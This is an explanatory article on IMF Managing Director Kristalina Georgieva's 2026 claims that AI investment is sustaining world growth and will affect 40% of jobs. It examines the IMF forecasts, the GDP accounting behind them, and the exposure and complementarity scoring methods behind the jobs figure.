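# The IMF's Kristalina Georgieva on AI, growth and the labor market

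## What Georgieva said in Bangkok

Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian economist, heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the organization through which 191 member countries monitor the world economy and lend to governments in crisis. On 12 October 2026, in Bangkok, she said that investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is keeping the world economy growing at about 3%, and that AI will over time augment, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of the world's jobs. Her remarks are sometimes dated to November because izvestia.kiev.ua retold Reuters's account on 20 November without mentioning October.

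Georgieva spoke on the opening day of the Annual Meetings, a week-long gathering of finance officials from the member countries of the IMF and the World Bank. She was on a panel called "Small AI: More and Better Jobs", organized by the World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, which finances development projects. Small AI is the Bank's name for cheap, narrow AI applications that need little computing power. The Straits Times' *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads* reported one example from the discussion, a system in India that lets a farmer who cannot read point a phone at a diseased plant and get the right insecticide. The other speakers included Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, and Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the president of Singapore, who co-chairs the Bank's advisory council on jobs. The event was about creating work in poorer countries, but the largest figure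 Georgieva gave was about rich countries.

### The chain of claims

Georgieva said that companies' heavy spending on data centers and the hardware inside them is keeping world growth at around 3%, even as scarce energy drags it down. She called this a "demand shock", a sudden change in spending. She said the gains go mostly to the countries that build AI or supply the parts, and she expects a second wave when ordinary businesses adopt the technology.

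News reports disagree about whether one of Georgieva's growth estimates refers to AI investment or AI adoption. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026), the investment boom could add half a percentage point to a full point to growth in Asia's advanced economies. Bloomberg and the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa (2026), which has the fullest account of the panel, attributed the same range to adoption. The difference matters because adopting AI across an economy changes how most of its people work, while building data centers doesn't have to.

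Georgieva said AI would affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, 60% in advanced economies and 23% in low-income countries. She warned against reading the low figure as good news for poor countries, saying it only reflects how little AI they use so far. In a January 2024 interview with AFP, published by VOA (2024), she had instead said that the more high-skilled jobs a country has, the greater the effect. If low adoption explains the 23%, the figure should rise as AI spreads, but if the kinds of work people do explain it, the figure will rise only as more people move into high-skilled work. The 2024 explanation fits the IMF's measure of exposure better, because that measure compares what an occupation requires with what AI can do, whether or not anyone is using it.

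In the United States, she said, the IMF already sees about 10% of jobs calling for AI skills, and these pay better. Routine jobs, made up mostly of repetitive, rule-based tasks, are shrinking, while low-paid work in construction, data centers and services is growing. Young people normally start in routine jobs and then "grow up the ranks", she said (Financial Express, *IMF warns, AI could hit 40% of jobs worldwide*, 2026). Without those jobs, the alternative may be working in a coffee shop. She said governments should therefore track employment, adapt their schools and universities, and work out how to raise revenue if less of a country's income goes to workers.

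The support for these steps varies considerably. The 3% is a forecast for a single year. The 40% is an estimate of AI's reach and doesn't show how many of the affected workers gain or lose. The findings on routine and low-paid jobs come from a single-country study that Reuters called initial. Georgieva's remarks on young workers and tax revenue were mostly conditional on routine jobs being gone or revenues shrinking.

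Banga, a fellow panelist, told reporters he was not convinced that AI would destroy entry-level jobs, and he expected much of the disruption to fall on the advanced economies that build large models. Tharman, who was also on the panel, was closer to Georgieva's view. He said demand for new graduates was already falling, but he thought the change would come slowly enough for people to retrain while they still had work.

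Georgieva called AI's effect on jobs "a slow-moving tsunami, but tsunami nonetheless". According to The Straits Times' *IMF chief alarmed at ‘slow-moving tsunami’ of AI for jobs*, which carried Bloomberg's report, she also said that nobody can yet picture "what exactly the world of work will be five years from now". In her view, governments can watch carefully and act on what they learn.

### Why the head of the IMF talks about jobs

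Employment is not the IMF's main business. The Nation's *Road to Bangkok 2026* (2026) likens the organization to a family doctor because it gives economies regular check-ups, treats countries in financial crisis with emergency loans, and trains officials. Job creation is more naturally the World Bank's work, and Banga has made it the center of his presidency there.

The IMF lends to governments in trouble, so it has an interest in how AI affects public finances. Governments collect much of their revenue by taxing what people earn from work. If AI moves income from workers to the people and firms that own the machines, software and companies, a government's revenue could fall just when it needs money for retraining and support. Central banks, another of the IMF's main audiences, also need to know what AI is doing to work. In Shanghai on 3 December 2026, Georgieva urged them to follow employment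 and wages along with productivity and inflation expectations, according to Azernews' *IMF urges central banks to prepare for AI-driven economic changes*.

At a banking conference in Madrid on 3 November, Georgieva named financial stability, debt and employment as the risks of the AI boom. Infobae's *La directora del FMI advirtió que la IA afectará al 60%* (2026) describes her concern about AI companies that borrow heavily and invest in one another. An economy that relies on AI spending for growth could suffer first from the disruption of work and then from a collapse in that spending.

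### Tasks, jobs and occupations

"AI will affect 40% of jobs" is easy to misread, partly because people use "task", "job" and "occupation" interchangeably. A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an invoice against an order. A job is one position, held by one person, and includes many tasks. An accounts clerk, for example, checks invoices, chases late payments, answers suppliers' questions and notices when something looks wrong. An occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as those of all accounts clerks.

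When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, what happens to the job depends on the tasks that are left. The clerk can illustrate each of Georgieva's three outcomes. If software checks the invoices and the clerk spends the freed hours settling disputes with suppliers, which is worth more to the firm, AI has augmented the job. If the software also decides which payments look suspicious, and the clerk now mainly scans paper and corrects misread numbers, the job still exists but AI has downgraded it. Vesti.bg's *Кристалина Георгиева* (2026) explains downgrading as a change that lowers the skills a job requires. Finally, if the remaining tasks no longer fill a working week, the firm may hand them to a colleague and close the position.

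Firms can make different choices, so all three outcomes may occur in one occupation at once. An occupation can also shrink for years without disappearing. Tharman had this in mind when he said on the panel that AI would displace people task by task. This is the main reason to think the wave will be slow, although a firm that has automated most of a clerk's tasks may still eliminate the position suddenly.

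### The number of jobs and the mix of jobs

Georgieva also distinguishes between the number of jobs and the kinds of jobs. Imagine a town with 1,000 jobs. Over a few years it loses 50 routine office jobs and gains 20 skilled ones that involve AI, plus 40 in cafés and on building sites. The town now has 1,010 jobs, but the higher total doesn't reflect the harm AI has done. Two thirds of the new jobs pay less than the lost office jobs, and a school leaver who would have started in one of those offices is more likely to end up in a café.

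On 16 October, Georgieva returned to the IMF's findings for the United States on a second Bangkok panel, whose speakers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. "The net impact is positive," she said, before adding that services do not pay a lot, according to Broadband Breakfast's *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026). She traced the service jobs to the AI boom, since people who profit from AI investment spend some of the money on services. The same spending that supports growth therefore also pays for the coffee shop jobs. On 12 October she had said the growth in low-paid work was "not a story to celebrate".

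Georgieva wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), an IMF blog article dated 15 October, that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Three days earlier, she had told an audience that AI was already reducing routine work. The two statements are compatible if the article refers to total employment and the speech to its composition. Her next words in the article, that "the nature of work is changing", suggest that she meant it this way, though this is a generous reading. A listener who heard only her tsunami comparison would be surprised to learn that she could not yet see an effect in the overall employment figures, and "positive" describes only the part of the American labor market that the IMF studied.

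### How the message changed

Georgieva first presented nearly the same percentages in January 2024, citing a new IMF report. She called AI "a little scary" but also a tremendous opportunity for everyone, and the report projected that about half of the affected jobs would benefit. The figure for low-income countries was then 26%, according to ABS-CBN News' *AI to impact 60 pct of advanced economy jobs*, compared with the 23% she gave in Bangkok. She first likened AI to a tsunami that May, in Zurich, and at a summit in Dubai in February 2025 she said the tsunami was already hitting the labor market. Her tone was calmer in October 2025. WAM's *IMF expects AI to be one of potential accelerators* (2025) reports that she told the IMF's members AI would take away millions of jobs, but compared the upheaval to the car replacing the horse and buggy. Within weeks she used the tsunami comparison again,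 at the G20 summit of large economies in South Africa. According to Charter97's *Глава МВФ* (2025), she also asked governments there for rules that would encourage innovation without favoring machines over people.

In 2026 Georgieva became more specific about who would suffer. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, she singled out young workers and the middle class, as Business Today's *AI ‘tsunami’ will leave young workers & middle class at risk* (2026) reported, while saying that AI had already improved about one in ten jobs in advanced economies. In Bangkok she added the growth figure and the contrast between more jobs and worse ones. She repeated the percentages and the wave metaphor in Madrid. By the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, she had shifted her emphasis to growth and competition between countries. She said 2026 was the first year in which AI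 had a tangible effect on world growth, and MercoPress (2026) quotes her calling the change "the fastest transformation in the history of humanity".

Georgieva's time frame has changed most. In Zurich, she expected AI to affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% worldwide within two years, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Artificial intelligence hitting labour forces like a tsunami’*. Shafaq News' *IMF: AI a “Tsunami” reshaping global labor market* quotes her in Dubai in 2025 as saying "the next short period of time". In Bangkok, the effect would come "over time", according to the early Reuters report published in Khaleej Times' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026). Three weeks later in Madrid, she again gave a figure, three to five years, which Folha de Pernambuco's *IA é 'tsunami lento' que ameaça empregos em economias avançadas* quotes in Portuguese.

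The IMF's percentages have no dates attached. They measure how far AI's abilities overlap with those people need at work, so each deadline is Georgieva's own judgment about how fast employers will act. The Zurich deadline passed in May 2026, five months before she wrote that AI had made no apparent difference to the job market. That doesn't quite make the forecast wrong, because "affect" covers a clerk who gets a better tool as well as one who loses a job, but such a loose forecast is hard to disprove. The Madrid deadline has the same weakness. It falls between late 2029 and late 2031, within or close to the five-year period for which she had said in Bangkok that nobody can imagine what work will look like.

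## How AI investment raises growth

Georgieva's claim about growth is easier to check than her deadlines because the IMF publishes the forecasts behind it. In her October blog article, she described two stages. AI investment is currently a demand shock that already shows up in trade and output figures, and she expects it to exceed past investment in the railroads, the electricity grid and the internet. Later, AI may bring a supply shock, a sudden change in what an economy can produce, if ordinary firms learn to produce more with it, though this is still a projection.

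### How a data center enters the growth figures

Economists measure growth by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Statisticians calculate it by adding exports to what households, firms and the government spend, then subtracting imports, because other countries produced them.

Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data center. It pays $4 billion to American builders and electricians and $6 billion for servers from Taiwan, whose manufacturers buy $2 billion of memory chips from South Korea. American investment rises by $10 billion, but imports rise by $6 billion, so American GDP rises by $4 billion. Taiwan's GDP rises by $4 billion and South Korea's by $2 billion, so world output rises by the full $10 billion.

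Growth is the change in output from one year to the next, so investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the company builds an identical data center the following year, the spending supports as much output as before but adds nothing to growth. If it builds none, output falls by $10 billion. An investment boom can therefore stop adding to growth while companies are still spending heavily. The IMF's latest forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

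US investment in information-processing equipment and software grew by 16.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, Estevao reported in the IMF article *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026). He concluded that GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI. Investment in information technology has reached its highest share of the American economy since 2001, according to Adrian and Gourinchas in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026). But investment figures include imported equipment, so on their own they overstate the gain to American output. The IMF expects the large import content of AI investment to offset its boost to the US economy, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

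Much of the money ends up in a few Asian economies. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, while the United States and China accounted for more than 75% of net AI-related imports in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, four suppliers, Thailand, Malaysia, Taiwan and South Korea, grew on average 4.4 percentage points faster than the IMF had forecast, while the rest of the world grew 0.3 points slower than forecast, Axios reported in *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026).

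South Korea is the most telling case because its economy grew even though it depends on energy from the Middle East, where a war has disrupted supplies. It grew at an annualized pace of 7.5% (its growth if that quarter's pace lasted a year), against an IMF forecast of 1.8%. Semiconductor exports outweighed the cost of energy. But little of this growth seems to come from using AI. As one would expect from a demand shock, AI's influence is "unmistakable" in the region's industry but less apparent in the rest of the economy, according to the World Bank's *East Asia and Pacific Economic Update, October 2026* (2026).

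### Holding growth up during an energy shock

On 13 October, the day after Georgieva's panel, the IMF published its October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, its main forecast report. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, up from the 3.0% it forecast in July but below the 3.5% growth of 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027. The Straits Times attributed the small upgrade for 2026 largely to AI investment.

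AI investment is supporting world growth against an energy shock, but growth is still slowing. The US-Israeli war against Iran has closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, to normal oil and gas shipments. The IMF assumes that oil will average $96 a barrel in 2026, nearly 41% more than the year before, and that the strait will reopen in March 2027. Expensive energy leaves households and firms with less to spend on other things. Gulf producers face a more direct loss. The IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3%, after forecasting 1.7% growth in July, and Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar each to lose around 16% of their output.

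The IMF says "growth is being reallocated across countries" according to how far each one depends on scarce energy or benefits from AI demand. Now 32 countries account for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in April. The AI boom is only part of the reason for that drop, because when the Gulf economies contract, total world growth shrinks and fewer countries are enough to make up 95% of it. Still, the IMF has downgraded 47% of economies since April, including several energy importers outside the AI supply chain, so a world average of around 3% describes few countries' experience.

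In the same week, Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, told Reuters that world growth would have fallen to 2.5% in 2026 without the steps that countries and companies took against the oil shock, such as drawing down reserves, finding other suppliers and using less oil. She added that the effect of these steps was fading. The 2.5% figure is not an estimate of growth without AI, though it can look like one beside Georgieva's remarks.

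### AI's own share of world growth

Georgieva gave no figure for how much of the 3% comes from AI. The IMF came closest in January 2026, before the war in the Middle East, when it said AI might add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth that year, according to Republic World's *IMF Flags Resilient 2026 Outlook Despite Trade Headwinds, Bets on AI Boom*.

The forecasts don't show how much AI has offset the war's effect on growth. World growth is forecast to be 0.4 percentage points lower in 2026 than in 2025. If only the war and AI had changed, that drop could mean the war subtracted 0.7 points and AI added 0.3, or that the war subtracted 1.2 and AI added 0.8. The IMF's July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the war, with its effects "being partly offset" by demand from the technology cycle. This supports the direction of Georgieva's claim but doesn't establish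 the size of AI's contribution.

Subtracting all AI investment from GDP wouldn't show how much AI adds to growth either, because without the boom some of the money, builders and electricity would have gone to other projects. The IMF also expects AI investment to keep pushing prices up, and central banks may respond by raising interest rates, which discourages other spending. An estimate of AI's own contribution has to account for the investment it crowds out, which requires a model of the whole economy. The claim that AI is supporting growth is well founded, but nobody can tell from these figures what growth would be without it.

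### From spending to productivity

The supply shock would come from workers producing more. Suppose an insurance company's staff can settle 100 claims a day, or 110 with AI. The company can then serve more customers without hiring, and still can after it has finished paying for the software. If enough firms make similar gains, the economy can produce more with the people it has, and output stays higher even if nobody builds another data center.

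Georgieva wrote that this could raise world growth by "half a percentage point annually over the next decade". The effect is small in any one year but accumulates. A world economy worth $100 would grow to about $134 after ten years at 3% growth and about $141 at 3.5%, which is 5% more. If growth then returned to 3%, the economy would remain 5% larger than it would have been otherwise, whereas a demand shock leaves no such gain when spending drops back.

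At the India AI Impact Summit earlier in 2026, Georgieva had said AI could raise growth by up to 0.8 percentage points a year, according to the South Asian Herald (2026). Over ten years, that would make output about 8% larger. Her later figure of half a point doesn't necessarily mean she has become more pessimistic, since it is a rough central figure and 0.8 was the most the IMF thought possible. Economists' estimates vary much more widely. In *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), the World Bank noted that estimates of AI's effect on productivity run from modest to transformative. It found that, on optimistic assumptions, the 2030s could be the strongest decade for world growth since the 1970s.

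The October Outlook is more cautious than Georgieva's article. The IMF wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand will turn into a supply shock. In its optimistic scenario, firms adopt AI faster and invest more, which raises world output by a further 0.6% by 2029. Most of the benefit goes to the United States and China.

Poorer countries may even lose at first. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) built a model for the IMF in which successive generations work, save and grow old. In the model, advanced economies with the right skills and institutions adopt AI early and grow faster immediately. Their investment also raises the cost of capital, so poorer countries pay more to borrow before they have much AI to use. Better education and other reforms that raise productivity shorten the wait and increase the eventual gain. Krishna Srinivasan,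 who directs the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, said such reforms could bring adoption forward by a decade or more. The results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how the first stage of the boom can delay the second in countries that missed the first.

### What the estimates for Asia measure

According to news reports, Georgieva estimated extra growth of 0.5 to 1 percentage point for advanced Asia and 0.2 to 0.8 points for emerging Asia. Reuters's report in Khaleej Times linked both estimates to the investment boom, while 24 Chasa linked them to wider adoption.

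The IMF's publications support 24 Chasa's version. Srinivasan (2026), in *Asia's New Growth Challenge*, wrote that AI could raise growth in well-prepared Asian countries by up to 1 point a year, compared with a world without AI. Across Asia, he put the productivity gains from AI and related technologies at 0.2 to 1 point, the same span as Georgieva's two ranges combined. In *Shaping Asia's Future* (2026), a March speech, Georgieva had also said that an estimate of up to 0.8 points depended on AI's effect on productivity.

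She repeated the range for advanced Asia on the day of the panel, at the launch of an IMF book about the region. She said there that countries would more than offset the pressure of aging populations if they "capture productivity and this growth", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026). The Asian figures are best read as estimates of what the region could gain by adopting AI, as distinct from selling more chips to American data centers. Asia has not yet achieved most of the gain from adoption.

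If Reuters's version is a mistake, it is an understandable one, because the investment boom is producing an effect of similar size. The IMF expects growth in advanced Asia to rise from 2.5% in 2025 to 3.2% in 2026, largely because of the boom, according to The Business Times' *IMF warns of slowing Asian growth, spillover from rising yields* (2026). That 0.7-point increase is in the middle of Georgieva's range. In emerging Asia, however, the IMF expects growth to fall from 5.6% to 5.1% because of energy prices.

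Her claim about aging is less certain than it sounds. Srinivasan estimated that shrinking populations would take about 0.3 points a year off Asian growth by 2050, which a modest boost from AI would nearly cover. But the countries she had in mind face much greater pressure. The IMF's book projects that countries such as China, Japan and South Korea could lose nearly 25% of their working population by 2050, or roughly 1.2% of their workers every year. Output usually falls by less than the workforce, because each remaining worker has more equipment to use. An extra point of growth would probably make up the loss, but half a point might not.

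### A slump in AI investment

The boom could also end before the productivity gains arrive. In the October Outlook, the IMF modeled a scenario in which companies find that AI isn't making them more productive and cut their investment sharply. US output falls by 0.8% as a direct result, orders to Asian suppliers drop, and the direct loss to world output reaches as much as 0.4% by 2028.

The slump then spreads through financial markets. Share prices fall and borrowing becomes harder. Households that own shares feel poorer and spend less, especially in the United States. Higher interest rates on government bonds reduce activity further. By 2028, world output is 1.1% lower than in the IMF's main forecast, and US output is 1.8% lower. More than half of the loss comes from the financial reaction.

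If the entire 0.4% direct loss came in a single year, global growth would drop from 3.1% to about 2.7%. This suggests that AI spending matters a good deal to global growth but doesn't account for most of it. The comparison is rough because the scenario assumes that AI investment falls steeply, not that it disappears.

A loss of 1.1% over two years wouldn't by itself cause a world recession. It would lower growth by roughly half a point a year, about as much as Georgieva hopes AI will add. But AI gains wouldn't offset the loss, because the scenario assumes they don't materialize.

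The financial part of the scenario has become more plausible as AI companies borrow more. Georgieva wrote that hyperscalers, the giant companies that run the largest data centers, have increased their share of newly issued investment-grade bonds from less than 1% to 10% in two years. Many cautious investors hold these bonds because rating agencies consider them relatively safe. The suppliers are exposed too. On the day the IMF released its forecast, investors sold AI-related shares across Asia, and South Korea's main stock index closed 5.5% lower. One day of losses doesn't amount to a slump, but South Korea, which had beaten its growth forecast by the widest margins, was also among the countries with the most to lose from one.

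### Output and employment

Even if the boom continues, it is a poor guide to how many people will have work afterwards. Building a data center employs construction workers, and the income from the boom supports some service jobs, but the construction jobs end when the building is finished. GDP includes what the company spent on the building and its servers, but it doesn't measure how many people will work there or what customers will do with the computing power.

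The later productivity gains do not determine how many people have jobs either. In an economy where 100 people each produce one unit of output, ten years of Georgieva's half-point boost would raise the total from 100 units to about 105. All 100 people could still be working, each producing 5% more, or 90 could be working, each producing almost 17% more, while the other ten had no job. GDP would be the same in both cases, although income might be divided very differently between workers and owners. "What matters is whether AI augments workers or automates jobs," Srinivasan said at the book launch.

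## How the IMF arrives at 40% of jobs

Srinivasan distinguishes between AI augmenting workers and automating their jobs, but it is hard to measure in advance which will happen. To estimate this, IMF researchers give every occupation two scores, exposure and complementarity. Exposure is the overlap between AI's abilities and those the work requires. Complementarity is how likely AI is to help workers in an exposed occupation rather than replace them. Georgieva's 40% figure is based only on exposure.

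The 40% figure comes from *Gen-AI* (2024), a staff note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues. The IMF publishes staff notes to encourage debate and attributes the views in them to their authors, not to itself. Georgieva, its managing director, has nonetheless quoted this one for almost three years, and her October 2026 article still linked to it as the source of the figure.

### Scoring an occupation

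Felten, Raj and Seamans, three researchers in the United States, published the exposure score in 2021, before the note and before ChatGPT. They started with ten applications of AI, such as recognizing images and translating, and 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech. A large group of online participants rated how closely each application relates to each ability. For example, *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) reports that understanding speech scores 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's overlap with AI is the sum of its ten scores.

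Occupations need these abilities to different degrees. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations, rates how important each ability is to an occupation and what level of it the work demands. Felten, Raj and Seamans multiplied the two ratings to give each ability a weight, then took the weighted average:

Exposure = sum of (overlap × level × importance) ÷ sum of (level × importance)

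Both sums cover all 52 abilities. A simplified example has only two: understanding text, with an overlap of 6, and lifting, with an overlap of 1. If their weights in an office job are 16 and 4, the job's exposure is (6 × 16 + 1 × 4) ÷ 20, or 5. If the weights are reversed for a building job, its exposure is 2. The scores are meaningful only in comparison, and here they show that AI overlaps more with the office job than with the building job.

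### From occupations to shares of employment

To turn scores into a percentage of jobs, Cazzaniga and colleagues counted an occupation as highly exposed if its score was above the median for all occupations. They then used figures from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) on the number of workers in each of 72 groups of occupations in 142 countries. Each country's share is the percentage of its workers who are in the highly exposed groups. To average these shares across countries, they weighted each country by its working-age population.

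The share of jobs exposed to AI was about 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets, 26% in low-income countries and almost 40% worldwide. Since an occupation has the same score everywhere, the differences come entirely from the kinds of work people do. In more detailed data, almost 70% of British workers are in exposed occupations, compared with about 60% in the United States, 41% in Brazil and 26% in India. Nearly 30% of British workers are in professional occupations, almost all of them exposed, while more than 30% of Indian workers are in agriculture.

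The 72 groups are coarse. Pizzinelli and colleagues placed surgeons below the median for exposure in their more detailed ranking, but Cazzaniga and colleagues named surgeons as an example of a highly exposed occupation. One possible reason is that the broader classification groups surgeons with other health professionals, many of whom spend more of their time on records and diagnosis.

### Adding complementarity

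Felten, Raj and Seamans deliberately left open whether AI would help or replace workers in an exposed occupation. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2024) argue in *What the AI revolution means for jobs, productivity and global prosperity* that the answer depends partly on the social, ethical and physical setting of the work. For instance, a court could use software to draft a ruling without letting the software decide the case.

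To capture this, Pizzinelli and colleagues chose 11 of O*NET's 57 descriptions of working conditions and sorted them into five groups:

- communication, meaning face-to-face discussion and public speaking
- responsibility for other people's results and for their health and safety
- physical conditions, meaning outdoor work and closeness to other people
- critical decisions, meaning how often workers make them, how freely, and how serious an error would be
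- routine, meaning how automated and how structured the job already is, with a higher score for less automated work

They added the length of education and training as a sixth component, reasoning that long training leaves more room to teach people how to use AI. The average of the six components, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the occupation's complementarity, written θ (theta). It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. A second formula uses it to reduce the exposure score:

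Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θmin))

Here θmin is the lowest complementarity of any occupation, 0.31. Hand cutters therefore keep their full exposure score, and every other occupation's score falls. (The formula in *Gen-AI* lacks an opening bracket and gives a different answer if read literally.)

Judges and clerks both work mainly with text, so both are highly exposed. Suppose each has an exposure of 0.80, with a complementarity of 0.70 for the judge and 0.45 for the clerk. These numbers are invented but fall within the real range. The judge's adjusted exposure is 0.80 × (1 − 0.39), or about 0.49. The clerk's is 0.80 × (1 − 0.14), or about 0.69. AI can do as much of the judge's work as of the clerk's, but society is less willing to let it act alone in court, so the clerk is more likely to be replaced.

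### Who might gain and who might lose

For the country figures, Cazzaniga and colleagues divided exposed jobs more simply, according to whether their complementarity was above or below the median.

| Share of employment | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity | All exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

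In advanced economies, the exposed jobs are split almost evenly between high and low complementarity. In low-income countries about 70% of them have low complementarity, so the few exposed workers there are less likely to benefit. The jobs most at risk make up 33% of the total in advanced economies and 18% in low-income countries, a narrower gap than for exposure as a whole. When Pizzinelli and colleagues compared six countries by adjusted exposure, most of the gap between the two advanced economies and the emerging markets other than India disappeared. Georgieva's contrast between 60% and 23% therefore makes rich countries look more vulnerable, relative to poor ones, than the IMF's research suggests.

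Within countries, the people in exposed jobs differ from those whom earlier automation hit hardest. In the United States, 68% of working women are in exposed occupations, compared with 51% of men, mainly because more men do manual work. In most of the six countries, about 90% of graduates are in exposed jobs. Jobs with low complementarity, whose workers are more at risk, are spread fairly evenly across earnings levels, but jobs with high complementarity, whose workers are more likely to gain, are concentrated among the highest earners.

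Georgieva (2024) kept to this division in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, published when the note came out. She warned that AI could reduce demand, wages and hiring in the half of exposed jobs in advanced economies that might not benefit, and in extreme cases eliminate those jobs. She later divided the outcomes differently, into jobs "augmented, downgraded or eliminated", but the note has no separate estimate for downgraded jobs. Downgrading is closer to a warning in the ILO's 2025 research, reported in allAfrica's *AI Threatens One in Four Jobs*, that partial automation could leave workers with fewer responsibilities, stagnating wages and less security.

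### Why 26% became 23%

The IMF doesn't appear to have published a reason for the lower figure that Georgieva gave in Bangkok. The estimates haven't fallen steadily, either. In January 2026 the figure for low-income countries was 28%, according to allAfrica's *Ai Skills Redraw the Global Labour Map*, which reported on *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026), an IMF staff note by Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues.

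The closest match to 23% is in *Unlocking the Potential*, a July 2026 paper about Africa by Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues. It applied the same method to the latest ILO data and found that 22.7% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are exposed, 9.8% with high complementarity and 12.9% with low. Georgieva linked to the paper in her October article, but when discussing private finance. Sub-Saharan Africa is also a different group from the low-income countries. The region includes South Africa and Mauritius, which the IMF classes as emerging markets, while the 2024 note counted Bangladesh and Vietnam as low-income.

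She may have used the African figure as a stand-in, or the IMF may have recalculated the low-income average from newer data. A recalculation could easily move the average by three points because it gives most weight to a few populous countries. A new employment survey in Nigeria or Bangladesh, or moving one of them to another income group, would change it noticeably. Three points is also small compared with the differences within the group, where the exposed share ranged from about 4% to 46% in the 2024 data.

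Georgieva attributed the low figure to slow adoption, which the formula doesn't include. Schindler and colleagues treat adoption as a separate input when they estimate what AI could add to African productivity. For adoption, they cite Microsoft's estimates, which start from activity on Windows computers and put actual AI use at 30% in North America, 22% in Europe and Central Asia, 9% in sub-Saharan Africa and 8% in South Asia.

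Exposure and use tend to go together because office workers have more tasks that AI can do and better access to computers, which may be why the two were confused. Georgieva's warning against taking comfort from the low figure still has support. Schindler and colleagues wrote that for sub-Saharan Africa "the main risk is not disruption but irrelevance", because countries that use little AI also miss its productivity gains.

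### What the cut-off decides

Because the cut-off is the median, half of all occupations count as exposed by definition. If workers were spread evenly across occupations, the share of exposed jobs would be 50% regardless of AI's capabilities. The world figure is lower because more people work in the less exposed half, in farming, construction and other manual jobs. The 40% therefore reflects how the world's workers are distributed across occupations much more than how capable AI is.

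Progress in AI therefore need not change the 40% figure. If AI's overlap with every human ability doubled, every occupation's score would double, as would the median, and the same occupations would count as exposed.

A stricter cut-off would give Georgieva a much smaller figure. If only the most exposed fifth of occupations counted, the share would be about 40% in Britain, just under 30% in the United States and below 15% in Brazil, going by the distributions that Pizzinelli and colleagues published. Britain would still rank first and Brazil last. Nothing in the method makes the median a better cut-off than the top fifth or the top three quarters.

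Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the exposure index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the total number of exposed workers, and that trying to produce one would not be prudent. They defended the index as a way to compare countries and groups of workers. Most of them later helped write the 2024 note, which repeats that the scores are relative. But the first finding in its summary is "Almost 40 percent of global employment is exposed to AI". Comparing advanced economies (60%) with low-income countries (26%) is a proper use of the index, but quoting 40% as the number of jobs that AI will affect goes against the researchers' own advice.

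### Scores from before AI agents

Felten, Raj and Seamans designed their index for "narrow" AI, which finds patterns in data and makes predictions. Pizzinelli and colleagues take this to include language models and image generators, but not software that can think and act autonomously or that works with robots. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, are closer to what the index leaves out.

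Agents mostly do office work, which already scores high, so they may not change the ranking of occupations much, but robots could. If robots learned to do a builder's work, builders would rise into the upper half of the ranking. But half of all occupations must stay below the median, so another occupation would drop out of the count even though AI had become no worse at that occupation's tasks.

Agents are a bigger problem for complementarity, which assumes that people will insist on supervising AI where mistakes are serious. Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledged that this reluctance could fade as the technology improves, and they tested a version of their formula that allows for it:

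Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − w × (θ − θmin))

The weight w is 1 when society is as cautious as the original formula assumes and 0 when it doesn't mind AI working unsupervised. At 0.5, the judge's adjusted exposure rises from 0.49 to 0.64 and the clerk's from 0.69 to 0.74, which halves the gap between them. At 0, they are equally at risk. Nobody has measured w, and it could differ between countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that where trained doctors are scarce, people may welcome medical advice from AI that patients elsewhere would reject.

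The researchers acknowledge that complementarity also depends on which components they chose, and they tested this by leaving out one at a time. With all six, more exposed occupations tend to have slightly higher complementarity (a correlation of 0.17), but without education and training, they tend to have lower complementarity (−0.21). The finding that AI will help many highly exposed workers therefore depends heavily on the assumption that long training protects them. Pizzinelli and colleagues grant that their argument for this assumption applies mainly to future workers, who can still learn to use AI during their studies, so it is less reassuring for an experienced lawyer whose training ended decades ago.

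### One occupation, different tasks

The IMF applies scores from O*NET, which describes American jobs, to 142 countries, so it assumes that a clerk in Malawi does roughly the same work as a clerk in Ohio. If the Malawian clerk keeps paper ledgers and has no computer, AI can currently take over much less of the work, but the IMF counts both jobs as equally exposed.

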